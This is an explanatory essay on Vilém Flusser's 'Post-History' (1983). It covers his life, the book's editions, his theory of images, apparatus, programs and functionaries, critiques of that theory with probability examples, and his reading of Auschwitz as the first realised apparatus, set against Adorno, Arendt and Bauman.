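# Vilém Flusser's "Post-History" (1983): the programmed society and the functionary

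## The book and what Flusser means by post-history

*Post-History*, first published in Brazil in 1983, is a collection of twenty short essays by Vilém Flusser (1920–1991), a Prague-born Brazilian philosopher best known for his writing on photography and the media. Flusser argues that Western societies now run on programs that nobody directs, that the people in them have become functionaries, and that Auschwitz was the first full realisation of such a society. For Flusser, an apparatus is any technical or administrative system, such as a camera, a ministry or a camp, that runs by itself to carry out a program (the English translation also uses the word as a plural). A program is a system of possibilities and rules, like a game, in which chance turns into necessity if play lasts long enough. A functionary is a person who works with symbols inside an apparatus and acts as a function of its program.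 "Post-history" is Flusser's name for the condition in which apparatus turn historical events into programs and repeatable images.

Flusser grew up in a family of Jewish intellectuals and had just begun studying philosophy when the Germans occupied Prague in March 1939. Sander (2002), in *Flusser-Quellen*, an annotated bibliography with a chronicle of Flusser's life, reports that he was stuck near Arnhem without papers for England until an English lawyer brought him across, shortly before the Dutch would have deported him to Germany. His father starved to death in Buchenwald in 1940. The Nazis deported his mother, sister and grandparents to Theresienstadt and later to Auschwitz, and murdered them. Flusser learned of their murders only after the war. He had reached Brazil in 1940, where he worked in business for some twenty years and did philosophy at night. In the 1960s he began to publish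 in São Paulo's newspapers and to teach communication theory and the philosophy of science. He moved back to Europe in 1972 and settled in Provence. He died in a road accident on 27 November 1991, two days after giving his first public lecture in Prague, where he was born.

### The editions and the form

The essays began as lectures, intended for universities in Brazil, Israel and France according to the University of Minnesota Press's description of *Post-History*. Sander adds that Flusser wrote the manuscript alongside a lecture series on post-industrial society in Marseille in February and March 1980, and finished the Portuguese version that December. Its full title is *Pós-História: Vinte instantâneos e um modo de usar*. The subtitle means "twenty snapshots and a way of using them", and the "way of using them" is a two-page preface. Some references, including Sander's notes on the German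 versions, date this edition to 1982, but his main entry and his chronicle both give 1983. A slightly shortened German text followed in 1990 in a larger collection, *Nachgeschichten*, and the complete German text in 1993. Rodrigo Maltez Novaes's English translation, *Post-History*, appeared in 2013 and a French edition in 2019, both long after Flusser's death. Chapter numbers differ between versions, so the English titles are a safer way to identify chapters. The 1990 German text combines the first two chapters and has no counterpart to "Our Shrinking", and "Our Dwelling" is the ninth chapter in the Brazilian edition but the eleventh in the French one.

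Each essay fits a fifty-minute talk, which the literary theorist Yves Citton thinks explains their speed. In *Post-scriptum à Post-histoire*, his afterword to the French edition, Citton (2019) calls Flusser a provoker of thoughts even more than a thinker, and warns that some of the shortcuts will shock. In "Our Rhythm", for instance, Flusser describes the supermarket as a prison whose customers queue and pay a ransom to get out. On a visit to São Paulo in August 1983, according to Sander, he described the book as a card game in which each essay is a transparent card, the reader can lay any card on any other, and each pairing uncovers something different. He called the game deadly serious and asked readers to play it with him. This method makes the book quick and suggestive but hard to test. A claim about television becomes more plausible when the same pattern turns up in an essay on schools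 or drugs, but the pattern may recur as much because Flusser habitually looks for it as because it is there.

### Images, texts and technical images

Flusser uses "history" to mean a way of thinking that linear writing made possible, in which events follow one another as causes and effects. Citton glosses it as whatever people can tell in writing as a chain of linear causes. Under this definition, a people without writing has no history, even though it has a past that includes wars and floods.

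"Our Images" describes how this thinking came and went. People make images to serve as maps of the world, but images also stand between people and the world, like screens. A painted hunt can teach a hunter where to aim, but hunters can also come to arrange their lives around it, so that they hunt in order to act out the painting. In Flusser's terms, they have then begun to serve the image. Flusser holds that writing arose when images' role as screens threatened to overwhelm their role as maps. The early scribes were iconoclasts, he says, and he names Plato and the prophets as people who set out to break the spell of images and make them usable as maps again.

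Writing arranges the elements of a scene in a line. In the painting, hunter, deer and sun are all present at once, and a viewer can go back and forth among them in any order. A sentence has to put one before another: the sun rose, the hunter set out, the deer fled. Someone who thinks in texts rather than images sees the world as processes instead of scenes, so it makes sense to ask what led to what.

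Like images before them, texts orient people but also come to obstruct their view of the world. Flusser writes that they eventually form "opaque walls in libraries". He coins the word "textolatry" for the state in which people live in the service of their texts, and gives political ideologies as an example. Costa (2007), in *Imagem e Linguagem na Pós-história de Vilém Flusser*, a Brazilian dissertation on the book, generalizes from this. Every period, Costa argues, has a dominant form of communication, which people gradually stop recognizing as a code and mistake for the world. A new form then has to arise to make the old one recognizable as a representation again. On Costa's reading, photographs and films arose to do this for texts, as texts had once done for images.

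These newer, technical images differ from traditional ones in that an apparatus makes them, not a painter. The apparatus is built from texts. The program of a film camera, for example, derives from chemical and optical equations. The camera takes in what Flusser calls the "symptoms" of a scene, traces such as the light that comes off it, and uses those equations to turn them into a picture. The picture looks like a window, and the viewer does not see the equations. If Costa is right about what technical images were for, they do the job badly. A scribe who wrote against an image could at least see the whole image, but most people who watch television have never read the texts on which it runs, and watching brings them no closer to reading them.

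"Our Communication" extends the point from cameras to all mass media. Science, art and politics produce specialised discourses, which Flusser calls trees because they branch. The media take these in, recode them into very simple messages and send them out to anyone tuned to receive them. Flusser says the media turn history into post-history, and he calls them black boxes, meaning systems known only by their inputs and outputs.

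The same chapter contains a second account of history, which explains why he finds the output so barren. He says that human beings produce new information, store it and pass it on, against the general tendency of closed systems to lose information, and that this accumulation is history. New information comes out of dialogue, but people who have all received the same broadcast have little left to tell one another. This described 1980, with its handful of channels, better than it describes a world in which anyone can publish. Flusser partly anticipated this objection in a passage that Citton quotes, where he says that talk among audience members mostly serves the media as feedback, and so produces new information only for the apparatus.

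### One announcement on the evening news

Suppose rents have risen for years and a party leader decides to announce a new housing policy. Told as history, the events form a line in which tenants complain, the party quarrels, the leader speaks, parliament votes, and rents fall or do not. A historian can list the steps in order and argue about which caused which.

If the party plans the announcement for television, the press office picks an hour that suits the evening news, finds a building site for the background, and cuts the argument to one sentence short enough to broadcast whole. Cameras turn light from the site into pictures, using optics and electronics that nobody present has to understand. An editor keeps twenty seconds of footage and puts it between a strike and a football result. The station can rerun the clip at midnight, and again a year later when the policy has failed. In the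 morning the press office studies the audience figures and starts on the next announcement.

This sequence illustrates most of what Flusser says about post-history. The broadcast determined the hour, setting and wording of the speech it recorded. The twenty-second clip can be repeated, unlike the quarrel inside the party. Viewers who have seen many such clips ask how they work and what effect they have. Flusser says in "Our Game" that it becomes pointless to ask whether a program is live or taped, or whether the man on the screen is a politician or an actor playing one.

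Flusser says that history moves faster in post-history than it did before, because the apparatus draws events in. A news program needs material every evening, so there will be more announcements, at a faster pace. In the first version, each step led to the next, whereas the televised announcement leads into a program that the station can repeat. The apparatus, he writes, "has become the aim of history", and he compares it to a dam across linear time. "Our Wait" describes how people experience this change. In linear time, every missed moment is lost for good and every act has consequences that cannot be undone, while in post-industrial time the present is a vortex that pulls the future in.

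Flusser's argument jumps from a limited claim to a total one. He first says that apparatus draw events in and "partially" provoke them, then that all of history, politics, art, science and technique have the apparatus as their motive. The housing example supports only the first claim. Somebody still has to draft the statute in linear prose, and a family that loses its flat loses a place to live, not a repeatable image. It is easy to believe that television shapes the timing and form of public events and brings about some that would not otherwise have happened. But Flusser only asserts that television has become the purpose of all of them.

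### Where the idea came from

The book gathers about fifteen years of work. The media scholar Michael Hanke dates Flusser's first use of the term "post-history" to 1967. Hanke (2015), in *Pós-História e Pós-Modernidade*, quotes a line from that year in which Flusser announces that post-history is on its way. According to Sander's page list, the line comes from an essay on fashion. Earlier scholarship had found the word only in letters from 1978. Gómez Vázquez (2025), in *Between "post-history" and the "new man"*, found it in a 1969 essay on the Brazilian novelist João Guimarães Rosa, with a meaning already close to the book's. Flusser says there that Rosa's syntax breaks with the line of ordinary discourse, that his stories take place outside historical time, and that Rosa himself "already lives post-historically".

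Flusser developed his media theory in the 1970s. In Hanke's summary, the essay "Line and Surface" (1973) distinguishes writing, which presents facts one after another, from images, which present them as scenes, and notes that film and television share something of both. If the new images do without linear thought, Flusser argues, society becomes prehistoric again. If they incorporate it, a post-historical society emerges, whose members can picture alternative courses of events, choose among them rationally, and so make history instead of undergoing it as before. He wrote a book-length manuscript on his theory of communication in 1977 and 1978 and gave the Marseille lectures soon afterwards.

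In 1973, then, Flusser used "post-history" for the good outcome, but ten years later he used it mostly for the trouble. Readers who know only one of the two texts can come away with opposite ideas of what he thought. The term also differs from "postmodernity", which Jean-François Lyotard had made famous in 1979 as a loss of belief in grand narratives such as the Enlightenment's. For Flusser the decisive change is in the medium. He took up Lyotard's word only later, after *Les Immatériaux*, the exhibition Lyotard curated in Paris in 1985.

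### Stages or layers

One objection to the sequence of image, text and technical image is that the stages overlapped. Medieval villagers learned scripture from painted walls while clerks in the same church kept written accounts, and television companies rely on scripts and contracts. The boundaries between the stages also vary. In a text of 1986 that Hanke cites, history begins with the first alphabetic texts, around 2500 BC, and ends with the first photographs in the nineteenth century. In Citton's account of the book, history coincides roughly with modernity, from the seventeenth century to the twentieth, and the preceding period is antiquity in one chapter and the Middle Ages in another.

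Citton replies that the chronological order is partly superficial. He compares the three-part scheme to a waltz and uses it to explore the present, in which all three layers exist at once. Flusser gives this reading some support. In a passage Hanke quotes, Flusser says that people still live on the magical and historical levels, and that they read television programs as if they were traditional pictures or linear stories. His definition of the technical image also fits this reading, since an image that depends on equations still needs texts, even if only a small number of people write and read those texts while a very large number look at the pictures.

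Read as layers that exist side by side, the scheme can accommodate the village church, but it does not show that one layer rules the others. "Our Images" needs that stronger claim because it says that images are now the dominant media. The only way to establish dominance is to look at what decides matters in particular institutions. In a newsroom it may well be the picture, while in a court or a tax office it is still mostly the document. Citton also leaves one fixed date in the scheme. He describes Auschwitz, the subject of the opening chapter, as the rupture through which the world tipped into post-history, and a rupture is hard to reconcile with coexisting layers.

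## How programs govern and what a functionary does

### Destiny, cause and program

In "Our Program", Flusser distinguishes three pictures of the world. In the religious picture, events happen for a purpose and add up to a destiny. In the picture modern science introduced, every event is the effect of earlier causes and the cause of later effects. In the newest picture, the world is a program, a game whose rules allow a great many outcomes, and chance determines which ones occur. Flusser calls a possible outcome that has not yet occurred a virtuality.

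A white hare in the snow can be explained in all three ways. A believer in destiny will say that the hare is white so that foxes cannot see it. Someone who thinks in causes will say that it is white because an ancestor's cells miscopied a particular gene. Someone who thinks in programs will say that hares' genes can be miscopied in an enormous number of ways, that one of these produces white fur, and that over enough generations it was bound to turn up.

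Under destiny, the question of freedom is whether, and how far, a person's free will can oppose the plan. In *Telematic Freedom and Information Paradox*, Wojnowski compares this to asking how freely a reader can interpret a book that is already written. Under cause, every choice belongs to a chain that started before the chooser was born, so what feels like freedom is only ignorance of the chain. Under program, Flusser says, the problem of freedom becomes "inconceivable", since there is no plan to defy. Because he equates the problem of freedom with that of politics, he concludes that politics ends too.

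Flusser considers the program picture less naive than the pictures based on purpose and cause. He says purposes and causes are chance events that people have interpreted naively. People treat the world as a person when they look for purposes and as a thing when they look for causes. He concedes that the program picture has its own vice, which he calls "imperialism", because it absorbs the other two and leaves no room for rivals.

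Wojnowski traces much of this to *Chance and Necessity*, in which the French biochemist Jacques Monod separates two kinds of chance. A throw of dice looks random because nobody can follow the tiny movements that decide it. A mutation is random in a stronger sense, because whatever made the cell miscopy its DNA has nothing to do with what the altered protein then does in the body. Two independent chains of events happen to meet, but each is still a chain of causes, so Monod's kind of chance does not rule out causation. *Most-historical Apparatus*, an article in the journal Flusser Studies, argues something similar about machine learning, whose output seems to arise by chance although every step is strictly causal. It seems better to take "program" as a way of describing very many causes at once than as a replacement for them.

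Purposes are even harder to get rid of when Flusser moves from genes to governments, because people write tax rules, usually for reasons they can state, whereas nobody wrote the genetic code. The rules may still produce results that none of their writers wanted.

### When chance becomes necessity

In a program as Flusser defines it, chance becomes necessity if the game is played long enough, so every virtuality (possibility) must eventually occur, "even the least probable". This is true only of some games.

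If an outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance in each round, and the rounds are independent, the probability that it has occurred by round n is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This probability is 63% after 1,000 rounds and 99.3% after 5,000, and it keeps approaching 100% as play continues. Flusser seems to have this case in mind, and his definition is nearly right for it.

Now suppose the chance starts at 1 in 4 and halves each round, to 1 in 8, then 1 in 16. The probability that the outcome never occurs is ¾ × ⅞ × 15/16 × …, or about 58%. Even if the game lasts forever, the outcome will more likely than not remain a virtuality. With independent rounds, an outcome is certain in the long run only if the sum of its chances over all rounds grows without limit, and here that sum is one half.

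The game may also stop before the outcome occurs. If each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the outcome and an equal chance of ending the game for good without it, the outcome has only a 50% chance of ever occurring.

So the "necessity" in the definition depends on two assumptions that Flusser does not state, that the chances do not shrink too fast and that nothing ends the game. Both often fail in societies. Engineers change the building code after a bridge collapses, which makes another collapse less likely, and states fall, which ends the game. "Long enough" can also mean centuries. An outcome with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 takes 693 years to become more likely than not, which is longer than most ministries last.

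A weaker claim holds for large systems, which process many cases at once, so unlikely outcomes don't take centuries to occur. An office that handles five million files a year will meet a 1-in-1,000 combination of circumstances about 5,000 times. If the rules treat that combination cruelly, about 5,000 people a year will suffer cruelty that nobody intended.

### The functionary and the passport

In "Our Work", Flusser describes the office functionary, who receives, stores, produces and emits symbols, partly by hand and partly with devices such as word processors. Unlike farmers and factory workers, who change things, functionaries change signs. How they handle these signs determines whether the apparatus employs and promotes them and how they retire. Because their careers take place entirely among signs, this "codified world" is reality for them.

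Flusser's example is a passport. Normally the person is the real thing and the passport represents them. In a passage Citton quotes, Flusser says that for the functionary, the passport is the concrete thing and the person on the other side of the counter is an abstraction. He calls this an inversion of the "vectors of meaning" and thinks it is typical of all functioning.

Suppose a woman's passport spells her surname with one "n" and her residence permit spells it with two. A clerk notices the difference. The woman knows who she is, but the procedure doesn't take her knowledge into account, so she has to get a third document certifying that the first two belong to the same person. When she brings it, the clerk corrects an entry and closes the case. The clerk has dealt only with the documents, which the woman was there to deliver.

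Flusser had himself been stranded in the Netherlands without the right papers, and the example is persuasive. But he doesn't explain why anyone would want clerks to work this way. A clerk who has never met the woman has little besides her papers to go on, and one who decided by looking at faces would let in friends and turn away people he disliked. The inversion causes harm when the papers don't match the person and nobody has the authority to decide in the person's favor. That is a fault in how an office distributes authority, and it is worse in some offices than in others.

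### Programmers and free choice

Flusser says that programmers are specialised functionaries like the clerk, although at first they will look like the dominant class. "Our Game" shows why through a film-maker at the editing table, who can cut, reorder and glue together history as a strip of film, as if from a god's position outside time. The film-maker still has to satisfy the technical, financial, ideological and aesthetic demands of the film industry, and so produces a program in accordance with other programs. Flusser calls this figure "a programmed programmer, a played player", and says the same of marketing executives, opinion pollsters and planning ministers. Citton adds that Flusser imagines each apparatus taking in what others put out, with feedback playing at least as large a part as orders, rather than a ladder of programmers with a commander at the top.

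Flusser's argument shows that everybody is constrained, but he tends to treat it as if it also showed that everybody is equally constrained. A studio head and an assistant who labels the reels both work under demands they did not invent, but only the studio head can cancel the film.

Consumers are no better off than programmers. In "Our Clothes", Flusser observes that people in New York's Washington Square dress to show that they refuse to dress like everyone else. He sees their clothes as "a system of uniforms for those who refuse to walk uniformed". People could once disobey the authority that set fashion. Now unseen programmers offer a range of outfits, including one for every kind of rebel, so a person who rejects the program does so by picking something from it. Wojnowski finds the same structure in the "dislike" button on social media, where users protest by choosing a response the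 system already provides.

This explains why Flusser does not count choosing among offered options as freedom. The chooser leaves the list of options unchanged and supplies information about which ones work. He seems right about who writes the list, but what is on it also matters. Choosing between two hats and choosing whether to leave a job are both choices among given options, but they do not leave people equally free.

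### Where the functionary came from

Flusser had been thinking about the functionary since his years in Brazil, where he wrote an essay on the subject, "Do funcionário" ("On the Functionary"). Bastos, in *Flusser and Kafka*, cites the Flusser scholar Rainer Guldin, who finds the word "apparatus" already in Portuguese essays of the early 1960s and traces the idea to three Prague sources: the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend; the robots of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*; and the impenetrable administrations in Franz Kafka's novels.

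Kafka matters most for Flusser's idea of the functionary. In *The Trial*, the bank employee Josef K. is arrested one morning without learning why, but he may still go to work. The court holds his hearings on Sundays so that they won't interfere with his job. The guards who arrest him say they are minor employees who can barely make sense of an identity paper. K. still believes he could smash the whole court at any moment, at least as far as it concerns him. Bastos sees in this the paradox of the functionary, who feels free because the apparatus is everywhere and therefore hard to notice. Flusser also drew a less dramatic figure from Kafka, a man who has been forgotten by an all-powerful but sloppy administration and who, with no thought of revolt, tries in vain to make it remember him.

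The functionary's other ancestor is the "mass man" that the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset described in *The Revolt of the Masses*, a self-satisfied person who has lost the beliefs that once guided people, behaves like a spoiled child and listens to nobody. Krause's *O funcionário fascinado* opens with a joke from that book, in which a priest asks a man whether he knows the Ten Commandments, and the man answers that he was going to learn them but heard a rumour that they were about to be dropped. Carvalho (2023), in *Vilém Flusser e a pós-modernidade, dilemas e enfrentamento*, reads the functionary as the mass man updated for a post-industrial society, but also notes a difference. Ortega thought that Western culture had lost its way and that a demanding minority, working through the universities, could lead it back, whereas Flusser thought that it had been heading towards the functionary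 all along, so there was no earlier path to return to.

### Freedom as play

Flusser proposes that people stop looking for a purpose behind the programs. Anyone who asks what the apparatus is for, or who secretly runs it, is still thinking in terms of destiny and will waste their strength looking for a culprit who doesn't exist. Once people accept that the game is absurd, he says, they can learn to play it. Whether they stay human or become robots, "players of the game or pieces in it", depends on how fast they learn.

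For Flusser, both functionaries and players play with an apparatus, but players look for results that its program makes unlikely, while functionaries produce the likely ones. The glossary to his photography book, *Filosofia da Caixa Preta*, defines the functionary as a person who plays with an apparatus and acts in function of it. It defines the photographer as someone who tries to put information into the image that the apparatus has not foreseen. The Flusser Club, a website on his work, quotes a similar line from the German edition of *Post-History*, where he says that freedom lies in countering the world's drift towards the probable "with the improbable".

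In "Our Inebriation", Flusser describes how artists withdraw from the culture into private space, have a concrete experience there, put it into a code and bring it back to the public. Citton sees this as the main hope in the book and points out that Flusser calls it the only truly political gesture, because it publishes something private.

Even so, the unlikely move was in the game from the start. Bastos quotes Flusser's comparison of the photographer to a chess player who looks for a "new" move and thereby realises one of the game's hidden virtualities. By Flusser's own definition, such a move would have come up sooner or later without the player. The player can change only the order in which moves come up, and how soon. That may be why "Our Dread" recommends delay and takes as its model Fabius Cunctator, the Roman general who wore Hannibal down by refusing battle. The arithmetic supports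 delay better than Flusser's talk of necessity does. If people can cut the chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 per round to 1 in 10,000, the probability that it has struck within 5,000 rounds falls from 99.3% to 39%.

Carvalho is not persuaded, arguing that if society really consists of functionaries, it will have no room for dissident programmers, and whoever controls the apparatus will also control the amusements. "Ghosts in the Machine", an article in Flusser Studies' *Vilém Flusser and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), accepts that play can work locally, for a photographer or a computer artist, but argues that it fails once apparatus connect to one another, and proposes withdrawal instead. Flusser could answer Carvalho that no apparatus has such complete control, but he would then have to give up the claim that everyone is only a functionary.

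### Objections

A more basic difficulty is that the theory may be impossible to refute. Flusser says that the virtualities of programs include attempts to expose them, and that apparatus gradually absorb their critics. A protest's failure then shows the program's power, and its success was already one of the program's possibilities, so no event could count against the theory. The best reply is that Flusser offers the program as a "perspective", and people judge a perspective by what it helps them notice. That is fair, but a perspective cannot then establish that politics is over. Narrower versions of the theory are better because they can be tested. For example, anyone can check how often clothing companies end up selling the clothes that protesters wore against them, and the result could contradict Flusser.

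Wojnowski objects that Flusser uses the word "information" in two contradictory senses. The idea of freedom as the production of something new depends on this word. For the engineer Claude Shannon, information grows with the number of messages a sender could have sent. One message out of eight equally likely ones carries three bits, since 2³ = 8, and a string of random letters carries more than a sentence of the same length because it is harder to predict. Information in this sense increases with disorder, or entropy. The physicist Léon Brillouin took the opposite view, that information is a reduction of disorder. His model was Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts the fast molecules in a gas from the slow ones. Flusser follows Shannon when he praises accidents and surprises, and Brillouin when he says that human beings produce information against the universe's slide into disorder.

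Wojnowski defends the inconsistency as productive because it keeps Flusser from glorifying chance. If Flusser relied on Shannon's sense alone, a random number generator would be as free as a person. A firmer defence is that Shannon and Brillouin can be measuring the same quantity, Shannon before a message arrives and Brillouin after. Before one of the eight messages arrives, the receiver is uncertain by three bits, and its arrival removes those three bits. This resolves the mathematical contradiction but does not explain why some surprises are worth having. To explain that, Flusser needs a second step, in which people recognise an accident as valuable and keep it, much as natural selection keeps a useful mutation.

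Park, in *Humanization of Objects and Objectification of Humans*, argues that Flusser is too ambitious in trying to reduce all the thoughts and attitudes of people in post-industrial society to elements of programs. Park mainly criticises the photography book, where Flusser claims that a person's every experience and value breaks down into individual photographs they have seen. Park finds it convincing that a camera chops up its operator's gestures, and extends the point to people tapping through menus on ordering kiosks. The claim that photographs do the same to everyone's thinking is far less convincing, and it is even odder to say this of film, which viewers see as a continuous flow. The same complaint could be made about *Post-History*, where Flusser writes in "Our Shrinking" that miniaturisation turns man into a "bit". In Flusser's defence, he could be exaggerating a tendency so that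 readers will see it, and film really is a strip of separate frames to its editor. This defence covers people who work on the apparatus, but it hardly applies to the audience, who are most of the people Flusser is talking about.

The most damaging objection concerns the camera. In *Appareil et caméras chez Vilém Flusser, objections et critique*, Huyghe argues that if the camera is an apparatus, Flusser's definition of an apparatus is false, and if the definition is true, the camera is not an apparatus. Huyghe's reason is that photographers can adjust the camera, setting the aperture and exposure time before each picture, and different photographers do so to different ends. Flusser writes that the film-maker functions thanks to, for and in the apparatus, but Huyghe notes that he never says "with". Huyghe also cites the film-maker Jean-Luc Godard, who described the camera as a black box with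 two entrances, one at the back for someone's intention and one at the front for the light. The coin-operated photo booth that Flusser describes in "Our Wait" does reduce the sitter to a function, but Huyghe considers the booth a way of administering photography that photography itself does not require.

Flusser has two answers. First, by "apparatus" he usually means, as Huyghe recognises, the whole industry around the camera, which a photographer cannot adjust by turning a ring on the lens. Second, the settings are themselves a list of options that a manufacturer drew up, like the outfits in Washington Square. But the second answer would also make a pianist a functionary, because a piano's builder chose its 88 keys, and nobody would call a pianist that. If the same technique can serve an automatic booth or a patient photographer, its use depends on the people who decide how to set it up,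 and they can decide differently.

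## Why Flusser calls Auschwitz the first realised apparatus

The opening chapter of *Post-History* is about Auschwitz, the camp complex in occupied Poland where the SS murdered about 1.1 million people, most of them Jews. It is Flusser's most serious attempt to show that people's decisions matter less than they seem to, whether they are deciding how to set up a camera or whether to run a camp. Novaes's translation of the chapter came out before the rest of the book, as *The Ground We Tread* (2012).

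### The argument step by step

1. Western culture steps back from whatever it meets and turns it into an object to know and manipulate. Flusser traces this habit to Judeo-Christianity and credits it with science and technology. It extends to people, and treating a person in this way is what he calls objectification.
2. Auschwitz carried objectification to its end. For Flusser, the unspoken thing about the camp is not the mass murder but the turning of people into "amorphous objects, into ashes".
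3. This happened in the form of an apparatus. The SS were its functionaries, and it made the victims function towards their own deaths. The two groups meshed "like cogwheels".
4. Once the program had started, it ran on independently of the people who began it, even though it contributed to their defeat.
5. Earlier horrors, including the enslavement of Africans, broke Western norms, so a person could condemn them and remain Western. Auschwitz applied those norms. The SS behaved like "heroes" and the Jews like "martyrs", and these were the West's own highest models.
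6. Nobody can therefore condemn Auschwitz and knowingly go on adhering to the West.
7. Other apparatus also run by inertia, escape their programmers and turn people into objects. They are variations on Auschwitz, whether they exist to kill, like those of a nuclear war, or claim to be "friends of mankind", like those of science and administration.

Flusser calls this intolerable and raises objections himself. SS men pulled gold teeth from corpses, as common thieves might, and the Jews of the Warsaw ghetto rose in revolt. He grants both facts but says they miss the essence of the event. He considers theft and revolt normal behaviour, and thinks the abnormal part matters, which is that people went on functioning in such a place. His reply is fair as far as it goes, since an account of what was new about an event can leave out behaviour that was already familiar.

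The contrast with slavery is much weaker. Slaveholders bought, sold and insured people as property, with the approval of courts and many churches. If objectification is the West's characteristic tendency, slavery applied Western models too. Duarte, in *Auschwitz as Philosophical Device*, points out that Flusser did not consider slavery a minor crime and had attacked it relentlessly in the 1960s. So Flusser was not indifferent to slavery, but his contrast is still inconsistent. The Nazis also broke some very old Western norms, beginning with the one against murder. Slaveholders did want living workers, whereas the SS killed most Jews within hours of their arrival at Auschwitz. That difference is a good reason to call the camp unprecedented, but it doesn't support the claim that the camp obeyed Western norms while slavery broke them.

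### Living on

Flusser says that a culture exists so that people can live together and recognise one another as subjects. By that standard, people should reject Western culture entirely, but he thinks they can't. Cultural models are "traps to catch the world", and someone without them cannot grasp the world at all. Nietzsche rejected Judeo-Christianity and, on Flusser's telling, went mad as a result. Shouting "Hare Krishna" instead is no way out, because the West has already caught Eastern models too. Flusser therefore sees suicide as the only alternative to carrying on with politics, science and art despite Auschwitz.

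Flusser says that people who want to "overcome" Auschwitz are behaving like ostriches, and that repressing it only moves it from the Poland of the 1940s into the post-industrial society of the future. He warns that it will come back in other forms unless people become fully conscious of it. He therefore recommends analysing the event in detail, in the hope that people can find the project behind it and "project" themselves out of it, and so out of the history of the West. The German version, as Guldin quotes it in *Golem, Roboter und andere Gebilde*, ends with the narrower hope of stopping the program from running its course and preventing a totalitarianism of apparatus. "As utopias de Flusser", an article in Flusser Studies, reads his media theory as an attempt to escape the history of the West.

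This advice is hard to reconcile with the start of the chapter, where Flusser says that explaining Auschwitz serves no purpose and that the real question is how it was possible. Nobody can analyse an event in all its details without asking how it happened. In December 1989, after a severe asthma attack and what he described as four days of clinical death, Flusser himself wrote to his friend Milton Vargas that he had woken with an indigestible question, how and why Auschwitz had happened. He planned a "Jewish book" that would, among other things, confess that it had no meaning, but he completed only the introduction.

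### The version of the 1960s

By 1983 Flusser had been working on the idea for about twenty years. His 336-page typescript *Unto the Third and Fourth Generation* dates from the 1960s but was published only in 2017, as *The Last Judgement*. The original title comes from the verse in Exodus in which God punishes children for the sins of their fathers. According to Batličková's essay of the same title, the work covers four generations, from the Renaissance to the years after 1945, and Flusser names them guilt, curse, punishment and penance. Their offence was to leave the cathedral for a world of objects, and as a result nothing seemed quite real any more. Flusser writes that medieval humanity was on its way to Nazism as soon as it walked out of the cathedral.

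This earlier text already contains much of the argument of *Post-History*. Flusser calls Nazi practice "the first example of the functioning apparatus" and describes Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportations, as its functionary. Duarte also finds in it the claim that "all apparatuses are gas chambers", and the question of how anyone can speak of human dignity after Auschwitz. The tone is more personal than in *Post-History*. Flusser, whose family the Nazis had murdered, writes that everyone over forty shares responsibility, that everyone has "a Nazi dimension", and that he has no excuse.

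The typescript also describes Nazism as the return of something bestial in people, and it argues with Nazi doctrine. Flusser calls race theory vulgarised biology, just as he calls Marxism vulgarised economics, and he insists on reading the party's theorists despite their bad grammar. By 1983 he had dropped both themes. He had also changed his mind about which apparatus came first. The typescript presents the Nazi apparatus as an improvement on Stalin's, whereas *Post-History* presents the Gulag as a variation on Auschwitz. The typescript's order fits the dates better, because the Soviet camps were running well before Auschwitz opened in 1940. So Flusser can claim at most that Auschwitz was the first apparatus to objectify people completely, which is a weaker claim than that it was the model for the others.

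### Adorno

In his chapter, Flusser asks "How can we live after this?" The German philosopher Theodor W. Adorno had asked in *Negative Dialectics* (1966) whether one can go on living after Auschwitz, and Duarte thinks the resemblance is no coincidence. On 23 November 1966, Flusser wrote to thank Adorno for receiving him in Frankfurt and to ask for his "new book", which he wanted to review in Brazil. Duarte presumes that the two men met, that the book was *Negative Dialectics*, and that it strengthened ideas Flusser already had.

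The letter makes a meeting likely, but it does not show what Flusser took from the meeting. Batličková concludes from a magazine footnote that Flusser had finished his typescript by early 1965. If so, he was asking about dignity after Auschwitz before he could have read Adorno's new book.

According to Duarte, Adorno and Flusser disagree about where Auschwitz belongs in Western history. Adorno needed elaborate concepts to find a place for it in a culture that stood for reason, whereas Flusser simply made it part of the culture's program. This slightly overstates the contrast. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Adorno and Max Horkheimer had already written that Enlightenment treats things as a dictator treats people, which is close to Flusser's idea of objectification. Adorno also thought that planned murder was latent in the unplanned violence of antiquity.

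Adorno also warned against saying that things have always been like this, since neither Genghis Khan nor the British in India gassed people by the million. Flusser agrees that Auschwitz was incomparable, but he also finds variations on it everywhere, and so comes close to treating it as just one case among others still to come.

Adorno and Flusser also disagree about control. Adorno compared the neon signs over modern cities to comets that announce a disaster, but added that people on the ground operate the signs and can switch them off. In Flusser's account, programmers lose the power to control or stop the apparatus once it is running.

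### Arendt and Bauman

Flusser dedicated the German version of the chapter to the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her report on Eichmann's trial, Arendt argued that unremarkable officials without pathological motives can commit mass murder as a matter of routine. She called this the banality of evil. It replaced the Kantian idea of radical evil, which she had relied on before the trial (Baudouï, 2016, *La banalité du mal arendtien*).

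Arendt had asked how a huge apparatus makes insignificant people destructive. In *Sulla banalità del male*, a newspaper article available in Italian translation, Flusser (1969) asked instead how a trivial apparatus, such as a school or a company, makes educated and responsible people petty. He says that everyone at a screw factory meeting would be astonished if somebody proposed discussing whether screws are useful. They have lost sight of the purpose and care about the committees instead.

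Arendt and Flusser differ most over guilt. Arendt held that a court turns every cog in the machinery back into a human being who must answer for what he did, and she supported Eichmann's execution. In 1991 lectures that Guldin quotes, Flusser said that no ethical scale applies to Eichmann, because he is a machine in human form that people can at best switch off. This is an odd claim for Flusser, whose whole complaint against the West is that it treats people as objects. Calling Eichmann a machine also clears him of blame.

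The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman is closer to Flusser. In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), which Batličková compares with the chapter, Bauman argues that technology and bureaucracy let people act at such a distance that they stop seeing whom they harm. His example is Willy Just, a German technician who worked to improve the gas vans used in Russia. In his report, Just discusses the "cargo" and its "thin" and "thicker fluids". The cargo was people who were about to be murdered and were losing control of their bodies. Just resembles the passport clerk for whom the document has replaced the person, though the consequences were far worse. Bauman's account is more useful than Flusser's in one respect, because he identifies a mechanism, distance, that researchers can look for in particular cases. He also makes a weaker claim than Flusser, since he considers modern civilisation a necessary but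 not a sufficient condition of the Holocaust.

### Possible or necessary

Flusser does not distinguish between these two kinds of condition. He says that the West contained Auschwitz from the start as "a remote possibility", and then that the West's program realises all of its virtualities as history unfolds. In any program, a remote possibility becomes certain only if the game goes on and the chances do not shrink too fast. The chapter gives no reason to believe either.

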